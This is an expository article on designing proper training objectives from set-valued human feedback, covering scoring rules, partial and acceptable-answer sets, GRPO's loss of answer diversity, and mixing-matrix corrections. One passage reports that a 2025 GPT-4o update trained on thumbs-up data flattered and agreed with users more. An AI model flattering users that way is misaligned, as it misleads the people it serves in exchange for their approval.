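# Designing proper training objectives when human feedback only marks sets of acceptable answers

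## Probability reports, scoring rules and feedback that marks sets

A training objective is the number that training lowers (a loss) or raises (a reward). It is proper when a model does best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities of the possible answers. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain and can check the next day whether it rained. Much of the feedback that people give AI systems is less informative. A rater may cross out one wrong answer, accept a reply without knowing whether a better one exists, or award three stars out of five. The standard theory of proper objectives must be extended before it applies to such feedback, and for some feedback no extension works.

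### Scoring a forecast

A probability report gives every possible answer a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For a yes/no event, the probability $p$ of "yes" is enough, because "no" gets the remaining $1-p$. A language model produces such a report at each step, assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a score to a probability report based on the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to find a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the modern definition in 1956. Write $S(p,q)$ for the average loss of a report $p$ when outcomes follow the true probabilities $q$. The rule is proper if $S(q,q) \le S(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$,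 so that no report has a lower average loss than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher average loss.

Scores can be treated as rewards, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) do in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, or as losses, as Waghmare and Ziegel do. Changing the sign converts one into the other. As a loss, the Brier score for a yes/no event is the squared difference between the reported probability of "yes" and the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability reported for the outcome that occurred. In machine learning it is called cross-entropy, and it is the usual loss for training language models.

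Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 and a forecaster reports 0.9. The Brier loss is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ on the 70% of days when it rains and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ on the 30% when it doesn't. The average loss is $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$, compared with $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$ for an honest report of 0.7. The table adds the log score (with natural logarithms) and a linear score, whose loss is one minus the probability given to what happened.

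| Report | Average Brier loss | Average log loss | Average linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Of the three reports, the honest one does best under the Brier and log scores. Under the linear score it does worst, and the false claim of certainty does best. The average linear loss is $0.7 - 0.4p$, which is linear in $p$, so its minimum is at an end of the range, here $p = 1$. The average Brier loss is $0.21 + (p-0.7)^2$, which is lowest at the true probability, $p = 0.7$.

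Gneiting and Raftery note the linear score's "intuitive appeal" but show that it is improper. The score also arises in a common way of training models. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability $p$ and "no" otherwise, and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "yes" is correct with probability 0.7, the average reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is the linear score. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on small models that choose between fixed options, therefore expects a model trained on this reward to be overconfident. The paper also describes a fix that subtracts from the reward the probability that the model gave to the option it picked. On average, training then follows the Brier score, at half the step size.

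A proper score may not single out the true probabilities. The zero-one score is 1 if the answer with the highest reported probability turns out right, and 0 otherwise. In the rain example, every report above 0.5 scores 0.7 on average. The score is proper because the true probability, 0.7, is among the best reports, but 0.51 and 1.0 do just as well. Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama (2021), in *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification*, prefer strictly proper losses because only the true probabilities minimize the expected loss.

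Strictly proper scores agree on which report is best but differ in how much they penalize the others, so the designer still has to choose among them. If a forecaster reports a 1.0 probability of rain and the day is dry, the log loss is infinite and the Brier loss is 1. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), which describes another small decision model, trains on a weighted mix of the two losses and lists the Brier score's bounded penalty for rare confident errors as an advantage. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

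### Where proper losses come from

All proper losses have one form, apart from some pathological cases with infinite values. Let $H(q)$ be the lowest average loss that anyone can reach when the true probabilities are $q$. For the Brier score on a yes/no event this is $q(1-q)$: zero when the outcome is certain, 0.25 when it is a coin flip, and 0.21 at 0.7. The graph is an arch. A function with this shape is concave, meaning that every tangent line lies on or above the curve. The Savage representation says that a loss is proper exactly when some concave function $H$ generates it through

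$$\ell(p,y) = H(p) + H'(p)\cdot(e_y - p).$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $e_y$ is the report that gives $y$ probability 1, and $H'(p)$ is the slope of $H$ at $p$. Where $H$ has a corner, $H'(p)$ can be any slope that keeps the line above the curve. For a yes/no event, $e_y$ is 1 or 0. With $H(p) = p(1-p)$, whose slope is $1-2p$, the formula gives $(1-p)^2$ for "yes" and $p^2$ for "no", which is the Brier score. Shannon entropy, $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, gives the log score in the same way.

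Averaging the formula over outcomes replaces $e_y$ with the true probability $q$, so the average loss is the height, at $q$, of the tangent to the arch at $p$. For a report of 0.9, the arch has height 0.09 and slope −0.8, so the tangent's height at 0.7 is 0.25, the figure in the table. Tangents to an arch never go below it, and the tangent at $q$ touches it there, so no report has a lower average loss than $q$ itself. If the arch has no straight stretches, every other tangent lies strictly above it at $q$, and the loss is strictly proper.

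Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, explain why the converse holds. For any fixed report, the average loss is a straight line in the true probabilities. Under a proper loss, the truthful report achieves the lowest of these lines, and the minimum of straight lines is concave. (They work with rewards, so their function is a maximum and convex.) A designer can therefore pick any concave function and compute a proper loss from the formula.

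### From scores to trained probabilities

The training data contain only inputs and outcomes, not the probability 0.7. Suppose the same question appears a thousand times in the data and the answer is "yes" 700 times. The average Brier loss over those examples is the one in the table, and a report of 0.7 minimises it. The same holds for each input separately, so total loss is lowest when the model's report on every input equals the frequency of each answer given that input, which is the true conditional probability. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that a loss has its minimum there, whatever the data, if and only if it is proper. For the log score, minimising the loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting probabilities in statistics.

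The guarantee covers a minimum over all possible models, but a real model can represent only some functions. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example where this limit leads to poor calibration. Reports are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. In the example, inputs with label 0 are spread evenly over the interval from −3 to 1, and inputs with label 1 over the interval from −1 to 3. The true probability of a 1 is therefore 0 on the left, 0.5 in the middle and 1 on the right. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve that minimises the log loss is badly calibrated. A constant report of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss.

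Błasiok and colleagues show that a model is calibrated when relabelling its own outputs cannot lower a strictly proper loss. If a model is right 60% of the time when it reports 70%, changing all those reports to 60% would cut its Brier loss on them by 0.01. A large neural network can usually learn such a simple adjustment, so a well-trained one should have made it already.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply the argument to whole answers from language models. They sampled many replies to each question, grouped those that meant the same ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models, trained only to predict text under the log loss, were well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence. Calibration became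 unreliable after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, or when the model reasoned step by step before answering. The change of objective plausibly explains part of the first failure, but it cannot explain the second, which also affected base models. For the second, Nakkiran and colleagues propose that a model can adjust its confidence only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will reach.

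Calibration on its own is a weak standard. Suppose half of all days have a 90% chance of rain and half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who says 70% every day is calibrated, with an average Brier loss of 0.21. A forecaster who says 90% and 50% on the right days is also calibrated, but has a lower loss of 0.17. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a paper on training language models with a judge model, reports calibration error but never uses it to choose between methods. The paper notes that, after recalibration, even a constant forecast at the base rate has zero calibration error.

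### When nobody reveals the outcome

Every calculation so far used the outcome, but human feedback often supplies a set instead. *Learning from Partial Labels* (Cour, Sapp and Taskar, 2011) starts with the example of news photographs. If a caption names three people, those names form the candidate set for each face. One of the names is right, but the software isn't told which, and it has to learn to match names to faces. Such data can be very useful. Using only the lists of characters that a screenplay places in each scene, Cour and colleagues named the faces in 16 episodes of the television series *Lost* with 6% error when there were eight characters to choose from.

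Feedback can also rule an answer out. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a paid online worker who would need a long time to find the right category for a picture in a list of hundreds. It is quicker to pick one category at random and ask whether the picture belongs to it. If the worker answers that a bird is not a heron, that identifies the right category when there are only two, but leaves a candidate set of 99 when there are a hundred. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, models that learned only from ruled-out answers reached about 95% accuracy with three digits to tell apart, and less than 60% with all ten.

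In an acceptable set, by contrast, every member is a good answer. A chess position may have several winning moves, and a player needs only one of them. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of valid proofs of a theorem and programs that meet a specification. The training data for such tasks rarely contain the whole set, and more often contain a single good answer, such as one mathematician's proof. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies this situation, which also arises in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate one good response per prompt.

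A still smaller piece of feedback is a verdict of accept or reject on one answer. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply is a common example. It records that a user liked the reply, which doesn't mean the reply was right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training reward. After the update, the model flattered and agreed with users noticeably more, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after starting to release it. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of any of them, but it said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

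Last, a rating may be coarse. A teacher may give three out of five to essays of quite different quality. If the task is to predict the mark itself, ordinary scoring rules apply. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026), on models that fill in graded rubrics, uses the ranked probability score. This rule suits ordered marks because it penalizes probability more heavily the further it is from the actual mark. But an honest forecast of the mark doesn't show how good the essay is compared with others that get the same mark.

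Cid-Sueiro, in *Proper losses for learning from partial labels*, extended the definition of properness to sets. The loss is calculated from only the report and the marked set, but the report with the lowest average loss must be the true probabilities of the hidden answers. Whether a loss is proper depends on how raters choose which set to mark, which Cid-Sueiro describes with a table of probabilities called the mixing matrix.

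Sometimes no loss computed from the marked sets can favour the truthful report in every possible situation. Cour and colleagues describe a case with three possible names in which every caption lists two people and one of them, say Ann, is always listed. Every face might be Ann's, or none might be. The photographs and captions could be identical either way, so any loss computed from them has the same average in both situations and favours the same report, although the truthful report is 100% Ann in one and 0% in the other. Training on such data will still produce some set of probabilities, so it matters which probabilities an objective rewards when nobody identifies the best answer.

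## Two meanings of a marked set, and what simple objectives do with it

A rater who marks answers A and B may mean that one of them is right and she can't tell which, or that both are good. The record is {A, B} either way, but a truthful model should report different probabilities in the two cases.

### One hidden truth, or several good answers

"Her sister is Jane or Mary" and "her sisters are Jane and Mary" name the same two people, but the first set describes what someone knows and the second describes the thing itself. Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, call the first kind of set epistemic and the second ontic. In these terms, a candidate set is epistemic and an acceptable set is ontic. To tell them apart, it often helps to ask what more information would do. If someone knows only roughly when a president was born, finding the birth certificate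 shrinks the range of possible dates, whereas studying a chess position with two winning moves doesn't change how many there are.

For candidate sets, the truthful report is a single distribution over the answers. It sums to one because exactly one answer is right. For acceptable sets, the truthful report is a separate probability for each answer, and these can sum to more than one. Couso and Dubois use the example of the languages people speak. The probability that someone speaks English is the share of people who speak only English, plus the share who speak English and French, and so on through every group that includes English. A trilingual person counts towards three such totals. The acceptance probability of an answer $a$ works the same way. It is the total frequency of the marked sets $S$ that contain the answer:

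$$m_a = \Pr(a \in S).$$

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with both kinds of set. A patient has fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The doctor suspects appendicitis or a kidney stone, and assumes one of them is the true diagnosis. To find out which, she may order a blood count and a urine test, both of which are appropriate. Puri and colleagues train a model to state a confidence for each of several answers. If the question has a single right answer, they require the confidences to sum to at most one. If it has several, they drop this requirement.

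The two readings also require different models. *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations* (2013) explains that a model of ontic data should predict sets like those in the data. With epistemic data, the aim is to recover the precise value behind each set, and a model that predicted the sets would only reproduce the raters' ignorance. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers sum to one, so they could represent beliefs about a single hidden correct answer. But they can't express that A is acceptable with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6, because those sum to more than one. For that, the model needs a separate output for each answer, such as a stated confidence.

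### Cases that are hard to sort

"Who won the 2015 World Cup?" has at least three correct answers: Australia in cricket, New Zealand in rugby and the United States in women's football. Suppose a rater marks all three. If the model has to guess which tournament the user had in mind, the marked answers form a candidate set, and a truthful report might be 50%, 30% and 20%. If raters accept any correct answer to the question as worded, the marked answers form an acceptable set, and each probability should be close to 100%. The designer therefore has to decide what the probabilities refer to before judging whether they are truthful.

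DDXPlus, a medical dataset that Puri and colleagues use, raises the same problem. Each patient description comes with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that the symptoms make plausible, and Puri and colleagues count every condition on the list as correct. The list is an acceptable set for the question "which conditions should a doctor consider?" but at best a candidate set for "which one does the patient have?" A model that outputs 0.9 for tuberculosis and 0.8 for pneumonia could be accurate on the first question, but these numbers can't be the probabilities for the second because they sum to more than 1.

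Suppose a question has one right answer and a rater has narrowed it down to two, A and B. Her set {A, B} is a candidate set. If the training software treats it as an acceptable set, it will reward both answers, although one is wrong. The acceptance probability still forecasts what she will mark, but it isn't the probability that the answer is right.

Preferences have the same ambiguity. When a rater declines to rank two replies, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) asks whether this is "absence of knowledge or knowledge of absence". Suppose there are three options, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and we know only that neither $b$ nor $c$ beats $a$. If the rater has a complete ranking that nobody has fully seen, $a$ must be better than both, so adding "$a$ beats $b$" to the training set is justified. If some options are truly incomparable for her, we can't infer that $a$ beats $b$,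 and the entry would be invented.

A rater can also be sure about some members of an acceptable set and unsure about others. Suppose she marks two proofs she has checked and leaves a third unmarked because she couldn't follow it. The full set of valid proofs is then either just those two or all three. Couso and Dubois note that describing such knowledge requires a set of possible sets. A model that accurately forecasts her marks will give the third proof a low probability even if it is valid.

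Sometimes the choice of reading makes no difference. If raters only mark one answer, the acceptance probabilities sum to one and both reports are the same. Schollmeyer (2019), in *A Short Note on the Equivalence of the Ontic and the Epistemic*, found that the choice also makes no difference in a less obvious case, when two distributions are compared by stochastic dominance using data recorded as intervals. With overlapping sets of answers, though, the two readings usually lead to different results.

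### The same marks under six objectives

Suppose many raters see the same question and mark {A, B} 60% of the time, {A} 20% and {C} 20%. If these are acceptable sets, the marks determine the truthful report completely. A is in 80% of the sets, B in 60% and C in 20%, so the acceptance probabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

If each set hides one truth, the marks determine less. C is right in the 20% of cases where raters mark {C}, and A is right in the 20% where they mark {A}. In the other 60%, the right answer is A or B and nobody has recorded which. Let $t$ be the share of those cases in which it is A. The true probabilities of A, B and C are then

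$$(0.2 + 0.6t,\;\; 0.6(1-t),\;\; 0.2).$$

Every $t$ from 0 to 1 fits the marks perfectly, so A's probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Couso and Dubois give the general rule, which comes from Dempster. The lower limit for an answer is the frequency of the set that contains only that answer, and the upper limit is the total frequency of all sets that contain it, which is its acceptance probability. Collecting more marks of the same kind doesn't narrow the range, because they don't record which member of {A, B} was right.

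The table shows which probabilities each of six simple objectives favours, and when they would be truthful.

| Objective | Optimum for A, B, C | When the optimum is truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Membership reward | 1, 0, 0 | Under neither reading |
| Set likelihood | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | One hidden truth, and A is right whenever raters mark {A, B} |
| Infimum loss (log loss of the best-fitting member) | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | As for set likelihood |
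| Log loss averaged over members | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | One hidden truth, and A is right in half of the {A, B} cases |
| Acceptance minus own probability | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | Under neither reading |
| Separate Brier score for each answer | 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | Acceptable sets |

The model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$. The membership reward is 1 when the answer is in the marked set and 0 otherwise, so its average is $0.8q_A + 0.6q_B + 0.2q_C$. This is linear, like the linear score for rain forecasts, and the model maximizes it by always answering A. That policy is sensible if the only aim is to have the next answer accepted, but as a report of probabilities it is wrong under both readings, because it gives C probability zero when raters mark C one time in five.

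Set likelihood takes the logarithm of the total probability on the marked set. Its average, which training maximises, is

$$0.6\log(q_A+q_B) + 0.2\log q_A + 0.2\log q_C.$$

The first term depends only on the sum of $q_A$ and $q_B$. Moving probability from B to A leaves that term unchanged and raises the second, so the optimum gives B zero. The remaining expression, $0.8\log q_A + 0.2\log q_C$, is highest at $q_A = 0.8$ and $q_C = 0.2$. C keeps its share this time because giving it zero would make the loss infinite whenever raters mark {C}. Set likelihood is proper only if raters choose their sets in certain ways. Here its optimum is $t = 1$, one end of the range, although the marks support $t = 0$ equally well. *Narrow Decision Models* uses this loss for questions where any accepted option is correct, and adds a Brier score that treats the accepted options as a single option. If raters always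 mark the same set, neither part of that loss affects how the model divides its probability among the set's members.

The infimum loss scores the model only on the member of the set that best fits its prediction. With the log loss, that is the member with the highest probability. While the model gives A a higher probability than B, every {A, B} counts as a mark for A, and the optimum is again (0.8, 0, 0.2). But if the model starts with B ahead, every {A, B} counts as a mark for B, and training by small steps can settle at (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), where the average loss is 0.95, compared with 0.50 at the global optimum.

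Cabannes, Rudi and Bach (2020), in *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss*, derive this loss from the principle of choosing, among all distributions that fit the sets, the one that makes the outcome easiest to predict. They prove that it leads to the right predictions if, for every input, the marked sets have exactly one answer in common and that answer is correct. The guarantee doesn't cover the example, because {A} and {C} have no answer in common. They also show that when the model must name one answer and every mistake has a loss of 1, the infimum loss selects the answer that appears in the most sets. The membership reward selects the same answer.

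Averaging the log loss over the members splits each {A, B} equally between A and B. That gives A $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$ and B 0.3. Couso and Dubois trace the equal split to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, and object that a uniform distribution may stop being uniform when the possibilities are described differently. Suppose answer A has two wordings that the software treats as separate answers, and raters always mark both. Each {A, B} then becomes a set of three, A's two wordings receive two thirds of it, and the optimum for A rises from 0.5 to 0.6 although the raters' opinions haven't changed.

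Cabannes and colleagues show that averaging can fail even when the sets share one correct answer. In their example, $c$ is always correct and appears in every set, but most sets also contain $a$ and $b$. Confusing $b$ with $c$ gives a loss of 2, and confusing $a$ with any other label gives a loss of 1. Minimizing the averaged loss gives $a$, a compromise between all the members, while minimizing the infimum loss gives $c$. On real datasets, the two losses did equally well when they added wrong labels uniformly, but the infimum loss did better when they added them only to examples of the most common class. The choice between even these two simple losses therefore depends on how the sets arise.

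### Subtracting the model's own probability

The fifth objective uses the fix for overconfidence from *Narrow Decision Models*, but replaces the known right answer with a rater's verdict. For answer $a$, the model's reward is the verdict, 1 or 0, minus $q_a$. *SanSi* (2026), which describes another small decision model, explains that the subtraction penalizes confidence. A wrong answer is penalized more if the model gave it a high probability, and a right answer is rewarded more if the model gave it a low one.

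A short calculation gives the optimum. Policy-gradient methods sample an answer, multiply the gradient of its log probability by the reward, and change the model in that direction. Since $q_a\nabla\log q_a = \nabla q_a$, the average direction is

$$\sum_a q_a(m_a - q_a)\nabla\log q_a = \sum_a (m_a - q_a)\nabla q_a = -\tfrac12\nabla\sum_a (q_a - m_a)^2.$$

Training therefore reduces the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the acceptance probabilities. If there is one right answer and the reward shows whether the model gave it, the acceptance probabilities are the true probabilities. *SanSi* compared this reward with ordinary supervised training in that setting, over three runs. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was lower with the reward in every run (0.064 to 0.093, against 0.079 to 0.100), and the two methods' accuracies were within a point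 of each other.

In the A/B/C example, the acceptance probabilities sum to 1.6, but the model's probabilities must sum to one. The closest the model can get is (0.6, 0.4, 0), which subtracts 0.2 from each acceptance probability and so understates all of them. This also can't be the distribution of a single hidden correct answer, because C would have to be correct 20% of the time and the model gives it zero. The reward has the form of a proper score, but the acceptance probabilities it scores the model against are not a distribution.

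Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, shows what the subtraction removes. Fan considers questions with one right answer and splits the membership reward into half a Brier score and a second term. The same algebra works for the marks here:

$$\sum_a m_a q_a = \Big(\sum_a m_a q_a - \tfrac12\sum_a q_a^2\Big) + \tfrac12\sum_a q_a^2.$$

The last term is half the probability that two independent answers from the model agree. It doesn't depend on the raters, and it grows whenever the model concentrates on one answer, right or wrong. Fan calls it the sharpening term and proves that exactly this amount must be subtracted. With true probabilities of 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25, subtracting half as much leads the model to (0.875, 0, 0.125), and subtracting twice as much leads it to about (0.48, 0.23, 0.29), which is flatter than the true distribution.

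A programmer can accidentally subtract twice as much. The reward contains the model's own probability, which the calculation above treats as fixed during each update. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) points out that this drops part of the gradient. A program that keeps that part, by differentiating the average reward in full, subtracts the whole of $\sum_a q_a^2$ instead of half. In the A/B/C example, this moves the optimum from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to about (0.47, 0.37, 0.17). The proper score comes from the update rule that holds the probability fixed, so maximising the average reward by another method would give a different answer.

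Under the last objective in the table, the model outputs a separate probability that each answer is in the marked set, and each probability gets its own Brier score. The squared distance is the same as before, but the probabilities no longer have to sum to one, so each can match its answer's acceptance probability. If each set contains a single correct answer that isn't identified, these probabilities are still accurate forecasts of the raters' marks, but they are only upper limits on each answer's probability of being correct.

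### What reinforcement learning does inside the set

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual way to train models on mathematics and code, uses membership reward, but an automatic checker replaces the raters. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and makes the answers with a positive result more likely.

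In the A/B/C example, this reward drives B's probability to zero because raters accept A more often. Suppose instead that they always accept both A and B and never C. The average reward is now $q_A + q_B$, so every split between A and B scores the maximum. A model that always answers A, (1, 0, 0), does as well as one that gives A and B equally often, (0.5, 0.5, 0). *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves this for any number of correct solutions, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) has a similar proof.

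Sampling tends to favour whichever correct answer is already more likely. If correct answers A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, a group of ten answers contains about six As and three Bs. Each correct sample gets the same push, so A gets twice as much in total. Lochab and colleagues show that the expected change in $\log(q_A/q_B)$ at each step is proportional to $q_A - q_B$, so a lead tends to grow. Even in a small simulated model whose correct outputs started out equally likely, chance gave one of them a few extra samples, and training then concentrated on it. An answer that falls far behind has little chance to recover, because at a probability of 1% it appears in only about 8% of groups of eight.

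Many training set-ups include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines, the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability $\pi_0(a)$ by a factor that depends only on its average reward $R(a)$:

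$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}.$$

Two answers with the same reward get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the checker accepts A and B. A stays five times as likely as B for every $\beta$, and as $\beta$ shrinks toward 0, the optimum approaches (0.83, 0.17, 0). The 5:1 ratio comes from the starting model, and training on this feedback doesn't test whether it is right.

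The ratio does change when acceptance rates differ. If raters accept A 80% of the time and B 60%, the optimum multiplies the starting ratio of A to B by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and nearly 500 million when $\beta$ is 0.01. A weak penalty therefore does little to preserve B, even though most raters would accept it.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the penalty often fails even when acceptance is equal, because a real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. In a toy example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, one imperfect model keeps the starting model's proportions among the valid outputs and gives a valid output 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single valid output and gives a valid one 98% of the time. When $\beta$ is below about 0.06, the objective ranks the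 second model higher. Reducing $\beta$ to get more valid answers therefore pushes training towards models that repeat a few of them.

Raising $\beta$ can also hurt performance. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared the KL penalty with rehearsing correct solutions found earlier in training, in a half-billion-parameter model. On the PantryPlan task, where the starting model's answers were already varied, the strongest penalty gave much more diversity than rehearsal and slightly more success within eight attempts (82.5% against 79.7%). On the MathIR task it again kept more diversity, but success within eight attempts was only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for rehearsal. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes swapping the two distributions in the KL formula. The usual penalty stays fairly small when a model drops some of the starting model's solutions, while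 the reversed one penalises the model for failing to cover them.

### How much diversity models lose

Fan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. The chance that a single answer was right rose from 51.5% to 55.7%, while the chance that at least one of 16 was right stayed at 83.6%, so the model got better at problems it could already solve sometimes. The share of problems where the model found the right answer but a wrong one won a majority vote rose from 15.6% to 16.8%. On a harder set of competition problems, success within 16 attempts fell from 56.7% to 53.7%. Changes of one to three points in such a small model are weak evidence that training destroys rare correct answers, but there is stronger evidence that it mostly concentrates probability on answers the model already gives.

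Each of these problems has one right answer, and Fan explains how a model can still stop producing it. Suppose the model can't tell two types of problem apart, and the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. Membership reward is highest if the model always answers A. It then never samples B, so if it later becomes able to tell the types apart, it has no correct examples for the second type to learn from. Without the sharpening term, the optimum is to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and a majority vote still returns A.

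Fan's proposed method drops the sharpening term for most of the training and brings it back near the end. In a simulation, this raised success within 16 attempts from 0.866 to 0.978. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final answer isn't directly available, so the method estimates it from how many other samples in the group give the same answer. If the software then subtracts the group's average, as GRPO does, a seventh of the sharpening term returns with eight samples per group, and all of it returns with two. Fan gives a correction that works for groups of three or more.

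Lochab and colleagues measured variety among correct solutions directly. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics problems, once with plain GRPO and once with an added penalty for spreading probability unevenly over correct solutions. The penalty raised average success within 64 attempts by 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 points. The average share of equations in a correct solution that appeared in none of the others rose from 0.182 to 0.215. Plain GRPO had evidently missed useful variety. Recovering it lowered single-attempt accuracy by 2 points for the smallest model and barely changed it for the other two.

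The gap looks larger in medicine. Puri and colleagues drew 30 diagnoses per patient from a model trained with membership reward on single answers, and 30 from a model trained to give three different answers at a time. The first produced about four distinct diagnoses per patient and the second about eight. Part of that difference arises because the second model had to avoid repeating itself within each group of three. But it also found more correct diagnoses, so some of the extra variety was useful.

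The right amount of variety is less clear. Lochab and colleagues aim for equal probabilities on all correct solutions, and prove that this is the safest choice if some of those solutions might later stop working. A KL penalty instead pulls the model toward the starting model's proportions. When a checker accepts all the solutions, its verdicts give no evidence about which target is better, so the designer has to choose on other grounds.

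## When a loss computed from sets is proper

Suppose every marked set contains exactly one true answer but doesn't identify it. The records show how often raters mark each set, whereas a truthful report gives the probability that each answer is true. The marking process, meaning how raters come to mark one set rather than another, relates those probabilities to the marking frequencies. A designer who knows enough about this process can choose a loss that undoes its effect on average, so that truthful reports are optimal.

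### The mixing matrix

The mixing matrix $M$, as Cid-Sueiro defines it, has a column for each possible true answer and a row for each set that raters might mark. The entry $M_{S,y}$ is the probability that they mark the set $S$ when $y$ is the true answer. Take three possible answers and a rater who always marks the true one together with one of the other two, chosen by a coin flip:

| Marked set | A is true | B is true | C is true |
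|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| {A, C} | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| {B, C} | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every column of the matrix adds up to one. The matrix can differ between questions, and Cid-Sueiro's general setting allows sets that leave out the true answer.

Let $q$ be the true probabilities of the answers. Raters then mark $S$ with frequency $r_S = \sum_y M_{S,y}\,q_y$, or $r = Mq$ in matrix notation. If $q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, they mark {A, B} 45% of the time, {A, C} 40% and {B, C} 15%.

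Now write $\ell(p,S)$ for the loss of a report $p$ when raters mark $S$. Its average is

$$\sum_S r_S\,\ell(p,S) = \sum_y q_y\Big(\sum_S M_{S,y}\,\ell(p,S)\Big).$$

The sum in brackets depends only on the report and the true answer, so it is an ordinary loss. Cid-Sueiro calls it the equivalent loss. In matrix notation it is $M^\top\ell(p)$, where $\ell(p)$ lists the losses for all the sets. The two averages are equal for every report, so the same reports minimize both. A loss on sets is therefore proper exactly when its equivalent loss is proper, and the same holds for strict propriety.

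This gives a test for any proposed loss. Let $L_A$, $L_B$ and $L_C$ be the Brier or log loss of the report when A, B or C is true. The simplest loss on sets adds up the losses of the members, $L_A + L_B$ for {A, B}. (All the sets here have two members, so this is just twice the averaged loss from the earlier comparison of six objectives.) If A is true, raters mark {A, B} half the time and {A, C} half the time, and the equivalent loss is

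$$\tfrac12(L_A+L_B)+\tfrac12(L_A+L_C) = L_A+\tfrac12 L_B+\tfrac12 L_C.$$

The last two terms shouldn't be there. Averaged over the true probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the loss is $0.85L_A + 0.60L_B + 0.55L_C$. This is twice the expected loss under the probabilities (0.425, 0.30, 0.275), so if $L$ is strictly proper, reporting those probabilities minimizes the loss. A model trained this way would assign 42.5% probability to an answer that is right 70% of the time.

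Subtracting the loss of the answer outside the set removes the error. The corrected loss for {A, B} is $L_A + L_B - L_C$, and the other two pairs follow the same pattern. If A is true, the average is now

$$\tfrac12(L_A+L_B-L_C)+\tfrac12(L_A+L_C-L_B) = L_A.$$

By symmetry, the average is $L_B$ when B is true and $L_C$ when C is true. The equivalent loss equals the ordinary loss, and the best report is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

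### Recovering the truth from the sets

The signs in the corrected loss come from solving $r = Mq$ for $q$. In the example, $q_A = r_{AB} + r_{AC} - r_{BC}$, which is $0.45 + 0.40 - 0.15 = 0.7$. In general the designer needs a matrix $R$ with $RM = I$, called a left inverse of $M$. Given one, the corrected loss is

$$\ell(p,S)=\sum_y R_{y,S}\,L_y(p),$$

and its equivalent loss is $M^\top R^\top L = (RM)^\top L = L$.

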